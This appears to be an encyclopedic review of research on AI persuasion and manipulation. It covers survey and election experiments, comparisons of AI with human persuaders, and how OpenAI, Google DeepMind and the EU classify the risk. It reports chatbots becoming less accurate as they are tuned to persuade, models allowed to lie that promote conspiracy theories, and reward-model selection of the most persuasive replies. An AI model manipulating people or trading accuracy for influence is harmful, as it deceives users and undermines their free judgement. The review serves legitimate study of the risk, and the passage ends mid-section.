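# Whether AI systems are a significant persuasion risk: laboratory studies and real-world effects

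## What the persuasion risk is and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or prefer. The systems involved are mostly language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write messages or, as chatbots, hold conversations. In controlled experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot moves political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. Researchers, AI companies and regulators disagree about whether this makes AI a serious danger outside experiments, partly because they use the word "persuasive" to mean different things.

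### Two expectations

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this worry in October 2023. In a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", but he gave no mechanism.

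An essayist on an AI-safety forum had already suggested one in 2021. The essayist conceded that nobody has a reliable way to change a stranger's politics in a short encounter, and that people probably exaggerate the influence of social media. Partners and close friends seem to change each other's views, but propagandists can't provide that kind of contact on a large scale, because each hour of it takes an hour of a person's time. A chatbot that serves as a companion, tutor or assistant removes that limit. On this argument, an AI doesn't need to argue better than a person to be persuasive, as long as it spends enough time with the user.

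Burtell and Woodside (2023) made a similar case in *Artificial Influence*. They imagined someone who watches a political debate and then chats about it with a virtual romantic partner, which steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. They also feared that a system talking to millions of people at once could shift mass opinion before political institutions had time to respond. Their evidence that personal messages work better was weak, because it came from figures on what customers say they want from companies, which don't measure whether messages change people's minds.

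Others expect the effects to be small. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, compares the present alarm with the earlier one over microtargeting, which means sending people political messages chosen to fit their personal data. Many people credited the data firm Cambridge Analytica with swaying the 2016 US election and the British referendum on EU membership. Simon writes that later research largely debunked such claims. He and a colleague, Sacha Altay, have argued that AI's effect on elections will probably stay limited too, because political views are hard to change, people generally distrust political messages, and attention is scarce.

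Simon accepts the laboratory results but questions how well they predict effects outside the laboratory, because the participants were paid to talk to the AI, while people at home can close the window. Altman and the forum essayist were talking about future systems, and the essayist mainly about months or years of contact, which a ten-minute experiment does not test. Simon could therefore be right about the next election even if the essayist is right about the next generation of companions.

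### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in this field, means changing what someone believes or prefers through communication, whether or not the claims are true. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, unlike honest argument, which gives them reasons they can inspect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for the AI developer Google DeepMind, contrasts a model that gives someone facts that lead to a well-informed decision about medical care with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful decision. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the EU's AI Act, focuses on free choice. It describes manipulative techniques as those that impair a person's decisions without the person noticing, or that the person cannot resist even after noticing.

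Many cases fall in between. A chatbot might make twenty factual claims in ten minutes, four of them false. It has given reasons that the listener could in principle check, but hardly anyone will check twenty claims during a conversation. An opinion survey taken afterwards would show the same change whether or not the claims were true. Measured opinion change is therefore evidence only of persuasion, and identifying manipulation requires examining what the AI wrote.

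Google DeepMind's researchers measured both efficacy, meaning whether the AI changed minds, and propensity, meaning how often it tried manipulative tactics, which they counted in the transcripts. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The models used manipulative tactics most when told to. The underlying paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health, and includes tasks with real stakes to test whether behaviour changed along with stated belief. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. If that holds up, no single score can express how manipulative a model is. King cautions that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

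People can be persuaded or harmed without anyone intending it, so Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of persuasion. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not meant to convince him of this. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of an interview in Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

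### How a survey experiment works

Most estimates of how persuasive AI is come from randomised survey experiments. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people online and choose 500 of them at random to talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a higher fuel tax. The other 500, the control group, talk with the chatbot about pets. Everyone then rates the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). The control group averages 45 and the group that heard the argument averages 55. The 10-point difference is the treatment effect.

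Random assignment justifies calling the difference between the groups an effect of the argument. Because chance alone decided who heard the argument, the two groups should have been much alike beforehand in politics, age and everything else, and the argument is the only systematic difference between them. The control group also shows how much answers would have changed anyway, since people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice or when the news changes. If both groups had started at 43, a researcher who only compared the chatbot group's answers before and after would attribute 12 points to the chatbot, though two of them would have appeared without it.

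Researchers usually report such a result as 10 percentage points (pp). On an agreement scale, this means that the average rating moved by 10 points, not that 10% of people changed sides. Suppose six of ten people rate the fuel tax at 15 and four rate it at 90, for an average of 45. If the chatbot raises every rating by 10, the average rises to 55, but the same six people still oppose the tax and the same four still support it. If all ten had started at 45, the same increase would have moved them all past the midpoint. A 10-point shift can therefore change no one's side or everyone's, depending on how many people started near the middle.

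A change in average opinion can differ in size from the change in the share of people in favour, as one experiment shows. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot, a video of a human advocate, or an unrelated video as a control. The chatbot and the advocate both argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to benefits, averaged over three questions, by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers recoded the tuition question as yes or no, the share in favour rose by about 13 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the first figure averages three questions and the second uses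 only one, but some gap is normal. Neither figure measures votes, since voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and often choose by party.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most studies reduce persuasion to a short-term change in attitude, while scholars of communication would also count behaviour, lasting revisions of belief and changes in how people look for information. They reread transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued with believers in conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". An average effect can hide these people if others changed their views a lot. And since the AI's replies depend on what each person types, no two participants receive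 the same treatment. The average effect can still be estimated, but it is hard to tell which part of the conversation produced it.

### Why ratings of persuasiveness mislead

Asking people how persuasive a text seems is much cheaper than measuring its actual effect. Chen and colleagues say OpenAI relied mainly on such judgements when it rated the persuasion risk of its o1 model "medium", and they regard the method as a mistake. They cite earlier research on political messages, by Daniel O'Keefe and by David Broockman and colleagues, in which perceived effectiveness rarely predicted actual effectiveness.

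There are plausible reasons why ratings of a text's persuasiveness don't match how much it changes people's minds. A reader who already agrees with a text may rate it highly but have no room to agree more. Raters are often guessing how a message would affect other people, and they probably rate fluent prose highly whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues think the resulting error could be large in either direction, which is worse than a known bias because nobody can correct for it. Anthropic, another AI developer, seems to have avoided the problem by asking people how much they supported a claim before and after they read an argument for it. Chen and colleagues accept that this design measures real changes in opinion, but they doubt its comparison of AI-written with human-written arguments.

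### Receiving and accepting a message

Chen and colleagues borrow a two-step account of persuasion from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message, which means encountering it and paying attention, and only then can the voter accept or reject it. Almost all research on AI persuasion, including sound experiments, measures only acceptance. Researchers pay or require participants to take in the message, a design known as forced exposure. Political campaigns, by contrast, spend heavily on advertising, doorstep visits and phone calls to get voters' attention.

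Whether AI persuasion is "significant" depends partly on which effect is meant. The imaginary fuel-tax chatbot moves its listeners by 10 points. If 2 per cent of the electorate ever talk to it, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.2 points. If human canvassers could have reached the same people and moved them by 8 points, AI has added 2 points per listener, or 0.04 points across the electorate. A writer can therefore make the same chatbot sound alarming or trivial by choosing which figure to report.

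If instead half the electorate talked regularly with assistants that lean the same way, and the effect were still 10 points, the population would move by 5 points. No human campaign has comparable contact with so many people. The forum essayist's worry in effect depends on numbers like these, while Simon's doubts about attention depend on the 2 per cent figure. How much a shift matters also depends on the kind of harm. A tenth of a point can decide a very close referendum, and population averages are irrelevant when the target is one minister who takes advice from an AI system.

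### How developers and regulators class the risk

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and moved persuasion to its rules on model behaviour, its limits on use for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion seems the hardest for persuasion to meet, since opinions mostly change slowly and can change back.

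The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calling it the one big change he was "definitely not okay with" and noting that persuasion was not even among the risks OpenAI marks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe offered a milder interpretation, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

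The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". It lists persuasion as one of the means, along with deception and personalised targeting, so it doesn't clearly separate persuasion from manipulation. The code's standard for model evaluations also includes external validity, which means developers need grounds for treating a test result as a guide to behaviour outside the test, such as a record of how the two settings differ.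 In July 2026 signatories and the EU's AI Office were still discussing how to implement the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September. The current wording is in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The company still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models because, it argues, the harm would unfold slowly and society can defend itself, and sceptics of the persuasion risk would agree with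 both points.

OpenAI has since brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, which includes harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. The framework sets graded tiers of capability for the other three risks (cyber offence, loss of control and weapons) but not for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. The company thinks that monitoring after release will often deal with influence operations better than tests before release, whereas Google DeepMind has built its manipulation tests around experiments with human participants. Such experiments can show whether people accept what a model tells them. Monitoring can show whether anyone is using the model to run a campaign, but further evidence is needed to show whether the campaign found an audience.

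## How far conversations with AI move opinions in survey experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots moved British people's opinions on political issues by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), was the largest investigation of AI persuasion at the time. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 issues, and randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions to measure the effect of each.

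The participants were UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each rated statements about one issue, such as housing costs or public-sector pay, explained the rating, and then talked with a model that argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation ran to seven exchanges and nine minutes. The paper's total of 76,977 participants is the number of responses, which came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

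### Model size and training for persuasion

If persuasiveness depended mainly on size, the few companies able to train the largest models would also control the most persuasive ones. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with an additional 1.59 percentage points of opinion change (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13).

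The cleanest evidence on scale comes from open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the researchers could give them all the same chat training. Among these, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.83 percentage points more opinion change. Among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, size made no reliable difference. The newer of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size, moved opinions 3.50 points more than the older one, which exceeds the 3.19 points that the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Outsiders can't tell which change in training made the newer version more persuasive, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next.

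The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They began by further training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

A reward model worked better. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, along with how far each one had moved the participant's opinion, so that it could predict the eventual change from an unfinished conversation. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

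Suppose a participant tells the chatbot that a higher fuel tax would punish people in villages without buses. The chatbot drafts three replies, one expressing sympathy, one stating how much fuel city drivers buy, and one describing a rebate for rural households. If the reward model predicts that these would shift the participant's opinion by 6, 8 and 11 points, the chatbot sends the one about the rebate. It can make this selection without anyone knowing why the rebate works on this person, and it repeats the process when the participant sends another message.

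For the open models, this selection added 2.32 pp to an effect of 7.3 pp. For the companies' models it added only 0.63 pp to 9.8 pp, perhaps because their drafts are more alike. A reward model made a small version of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a strong persuader without going through a company's safeguards, but training the reward model would take tens of thousands of conversations with opinion ratings before and after.

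### The information prompt

Instructions affected persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, including a basic one that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Its average advantage across the experiments was 2.29 points.

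Two well-known techniques from research on human persuaders did worse than the basic prompt. In deep canvassing, the persuader first asks at length about the listener's own views. Moral reframing ties a position to the listener's values. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may fail only when an AI uses them, for example because people find it less empathetic than a human.

The information prompt seems to work by raising information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own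 models.

This doesn't prove that the claims themselves change minds. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer or better organised. The reward model's results suggest that something else matters too. It raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 pp each would explain about 0.35 pp of its 2.32 pp gain. The rest may come from choosing better claims, or from qualities that the researchers didn't measure.

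A later experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly limited how much information an AI could give. The AI had to write replies of about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. Conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect on opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points. The limit changed the length and speed of replies as well as their content, but in a separate analysis the number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of words. The loss comes to about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the earlier figure, which is consistent with each additional claim adding less than the one before.

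### Personalisation

In the Science experiments, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. That is a small gain compared with what people who worried about Cambridge Analytica expected from microtargeting. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening rating and written explanation. In other conditions, they used personal data such as age, education, ideology and party to train the model or the reward model. No method added more than one point.

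Earlier studies had disagreed about whether tailoring messages to people makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored using people's data were not statistically significantly more persuasive than its generic ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that people rated messages matching their politics as more persuasive and would give slightly more money to politicians who used them. Such ratings are a poor guide to actual persuasion. A true gain of half a point would also be too small for most experiments to detect, so the earlier null result is compatible with the later positive one.

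Adapting to a listener may still be useful despite the small gain from personal data, because the AI without that data could also respond to whatever the person typed. The comparison therefore measures only the value of knowing something beforehand. The data were also limited, since a questionnaire with a few demographic items contains much less than a companion chatbot could learn over a year.

### Accuracy

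The models in the Science experiments made 466,769 checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, the threshold for calling a claim accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Imitation training made models nearly 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive. Size was an exception, since among the open models with the same chat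 training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The evidence suggests that false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions is more informative. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims therefore look like a by-product of producing so many, perhaps because a model that has to make 25 factual claims in nine minutes runs short of accurate ones.

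False claims don't seem to be less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. How much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. So a campaign that cares only about winning people over has little reason to check its chatbot's facts. Checking them wouldn't remove every problem, though. David Rand, a senior author of the Science paper, says in an article on AIhub that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

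### The most persuasive combination

To estimate how far a determined persuader could move opinions, the Science team trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the combination of language model, training, prompt and personalisation. They used it to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then checked how much opinions had changed in them. They made each conversation's prediction without using its own result, so none could be selected because of a lucky outcome.

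In these 500 conversations, the average effect was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 overall. Among participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

This estimate covers models available up to May 2025 and is not an upper limit on AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, models with the information prompt averaged 13.9 percentage points, close to the estimated maximum, even though the researchers did not search for the best combination. However, those experiments used only ten issues, which competitive debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue best.

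### Elections in three countries

People may care more about who becomes president than about an issue such as a fuel tax. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Before and after the conversation, they said how they would vote if the election were that day.

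The table compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the opponent. Each figure is the difference between the two groups in the share who said they would vote for that candidate.

| Election | Candidate | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
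| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences overstate what one campaign would gain, because the chatbots moved the two groups in opposite directions. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who heard the case for her, and the corresponding rise for Trump was 1.4 points.

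The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris. In experiments on ordinary campaign messages, people were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. But the three experiments also differed in timing and in the chatbots' instructions, so comparing the countries can't show why the effects differed.

The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they argued for more likely to say they would vote. Trump and Harris supporters who heard the case for their own candidate rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than fellow supporters who heard the opposing case. The difference was 4 to 5 points among those who hadn't already been certain to vote. Hearing the opposing case did not noticeably reduce supporters' likelihood of voting. In Canada there was no significant overall effect on the likelihood of voting,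 and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters showed one.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Among participants who heard such a chatbot argue for Poilievre, the share intending to vote for him rose by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 points when the chatbot could use facts. For the other three candidates, the restriction made no significant difference to stated vote choice. Lin and colleagues conclude from all their results that the models persuaded mainly through facts and evidence, which agrees with the British experiments. However, among the vote-choice results, only those for Poilievre clearly support this conclusion.

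Lin and colleagues also report that models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know" and point out that it happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. If rival campaigns used the same chatbot with the same instructions to be truthful, one could still spread more falsehoods.

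### Conspiracy beliefs

An earlier experiment with people who believed conspiracy theories supports the idea that AI persuades through facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 believers and answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started out 80% confident would typically end up around 64%. Some of the change was still present two months later, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories declined too. These results challenge an influential view in psychology that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they satisfy emotional needs.

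Science later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors' screening rules differed between the manuscript and the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors say that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, but Science was still evaluating them when it published the notice. Stronger support comes from two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, which reproduced the result, according to the political scientist Brendan Nyhan in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

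Others have extended the method to particular conspiracy theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting fall in antisemitic beliefs and warmer attitudes towards Jews. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) reports that researchers have more recently used a chatbot against theories that are still taking shape.

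Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversation with AI favours the truth. Each of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, either with a model that argued against it or with one that argued for it and had permission to lie. Both kinds of model changed beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, and came away trusting AI more.

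Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the model that argued against the theory greatly improved their posts, while the model that argued for it had little effect. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This fits with the finding that falsehood is a by-product of persuasion in ordinary politics. A model can find true facts to support either side of a dispute about taxes, but few to support a false theory.

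### Conversation compared with a written message

In the Science experiments, talking with a model changed opinions more than reading a message it had written. Some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved their opinions by 6 to 7 percentage points. Conversation added another 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5, which the researchers put at 41% and 52% more than the message alone.

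Seven months earlier, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had reported that conversation had no significant advantage over a generic message. GPT-4 tried to persuade Americans about immigration in one experiment and about political topics in schools in another, nearly always arguing against their existing views. Some participants read a generic message and some read one tailored to them. Others spent six turns arguing with the model, or six turns in a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to help them persuade themselves. Most of these treatments shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

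The experiments by Argyle and colleagues were much smaller, with 1,862 and 1,819 participants divided among six conditions, or roughly 300 in each. The researchers calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they would probably have noticed an advantage of 3 pp like the one in Britain. But conversation may multiply the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount. An advantage of 41% to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp is between 1 and 2 pp, which their experiments could have missed. Sample size could therefore explain part of the disagreement. In some of their comparisons, however, the written messages did slightly better than the conversations, so their results don't suggest that conversation had an advantage too small to detect.

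The content of the conversations seems to better explain why conversation was more persuasive than a written message in some experiments but not in others. To isolate the effect of taking part in a conversation, Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every format except the motivational interview. They also told the model that argued with participants to imitate ordinary citizens' attempts at persuasion. In the British experiments, the conversation could last up to ten turns and add new facts at each one, while the written message was limited to 200 words. If people are persuaded by facts, conversation should be more persuasive only when it contains more of them. The AI with shortened replies fits this explanation, because it was less persuasive than the unrestricted AI despite having as many turns.

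That account does not explain why even the written messages worked about twice as well in Britain. Newer models, different measures of opinion and less divisive issues may all have contributed. Immigration and school politics are among the most contested subjects in the United States, while participants had probably barely considered many of the 707 British issues. A cleaner test of format would compare a conversation with a written text containing the same number of claims. Even if the text did equally well, the chatbot might still have a practical advantage, because it can make twenty claims while answering a person's own questions, and few people would read an essay containing the same twenty.

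### Petitions, donations and voting

The experiments described so far measured what people said they thought or would do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what participants did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

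Compared with a neutral conversation with an AI, a persuasive one raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants who had the persuasive conversation also gave the sponsoring organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They clicked slightly more in a dull task that raised money for it, but that effect depended on a single petition about child poverty.

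The techniques that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best of eight strategies at increasing support for the petition, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. How much participants felt they had learned predicted how far their opinions moved, but not whether they signed.

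Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated, but their data are too limited to support this. The second experiment compares only eight strategies, so its results are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal of the information prompt's ranking is more informative, and an exploratory analysis suggests a reason for it. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did, and who needed a reason to act now rather than more arguments.

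The effect was larger in another experiment, which measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The researchers told the model to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts may still help when they are about the result of acting and not just the merits of the cause. But people were giving away a small windfall, which is easier to give up than money they already had.

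None of these experiments measured whether participants voted. The closest measure, used in the election studies, was participants' stated likelihood of voting, but many people who say they will vote do not. People can sign a petition in a minute, right after the conversation, while voting may be weeks away and require a trip to a polling station.

### Limits of survey experiments

Some participants may report the opinions they think the researcher wants. This probably explains only part of the opinion change, because some of the change lasted a month in the Science experiments, and people who were only being polite would have had little reason to repeat their answer. Politeness is also less likely to explain why people signed a real petition, although participants in a paid study may feel some pressure to cooperate.

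The participants had volunteered for online research, and the UK sample was not representative. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained nearly the same results after weighting it by age, sex and education, but weighting can't correct for a willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot. They argue that the ranking of techniques should carry over to other settings better than the effect sizes. That seems reasonable for opinions, but the petition results suggest that the ranking can change when the aim is to make people act.

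Researchers also told participants, in consent forms and instructions, that they might be talking to an AI, or even that the AI would try to persuade them. A covert persuader might meet less resistance. The difference may be small, since labelling messages as AI-written did not reduce their effect in earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. A covert persuader would still have to get people to talk to it without paying them.

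Each participant also heard from only one side. In an election campaign, a voter who talks with one party's chatbot will also see the other party's advertisements, and perhaps talk with its chatbot too. If equal numbers of Americans had talked with the Harris and Trump chatbots, the changes in vote intention that Lin and colleagues measured would have largely cancelled out. Large effects on individual voters can therefore leave the result of an election almost unchanged, unless one side reaches many more people or has a much more persuasive chatbot.

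## AI compared with human persuaders and campaign advertisements

Campaigns were changing people's opinions long before chatbots existed, so a persuasive AI adds to the risk only if it persuades better or more cheaply than people do. An experiment that compares a chatbot only with a control group can't test this, and Chen and colleagues point out that experiments on AI conversations have typically had no human comparison.

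How AI compares with human persuaders depends on who those humans are. Amateurs paid a flat fee are easier to outperform than professionals who can earn a bonus for changing people's minds.

### Single written messages

The earliest comparisons used static messages. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Some read articles from covert propaganda campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. Others read articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Everyone then rated claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

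Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the difference between GPT-3 and the original propaganda could have been due to chance. When the researchers also improved GPT-3's instructions and counted only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because they used the survey results to identify the best articles, while a propagandist would have to choose before publishing. The original propaganda was also a low standard for comparison, since it contained typing errors and only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy.

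In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written messages with human-written ones that had already proved persuasive in earlier research. In spring 2024, they asked 25,982 American adults for their opinion on one of ten policies. A control group answered without reading anything, while the others first read a message of about 200 words, written either by a person or by one of 24 language models. Messages from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

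The models ranged in size from 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to several hundred billion or more. The estimates imply that each tenfold increase in size made a model about 2.9 percentage points more persuasive, so growing from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion would help only as much as growing from 1 billion to 10 billion. A curve that flattens faster fitted the data slightly better, and it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

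Persuasiveness probably leveled off with model size because the smallest models often failed at the basic task, while the largest already did it perfectly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether each message was legible, on topic and on the right side of the issue. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. A 200-word message may leave a better model little room to be more persuasive, so this plateau is weak evidence about conversations.

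In commercial advertising, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for AI, with participants preferring its advertisements to human-made ones 59.1% of the time. This result measures which advertisements participants liked, not whether the advertisements changed their minds.

### Live human opponents

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

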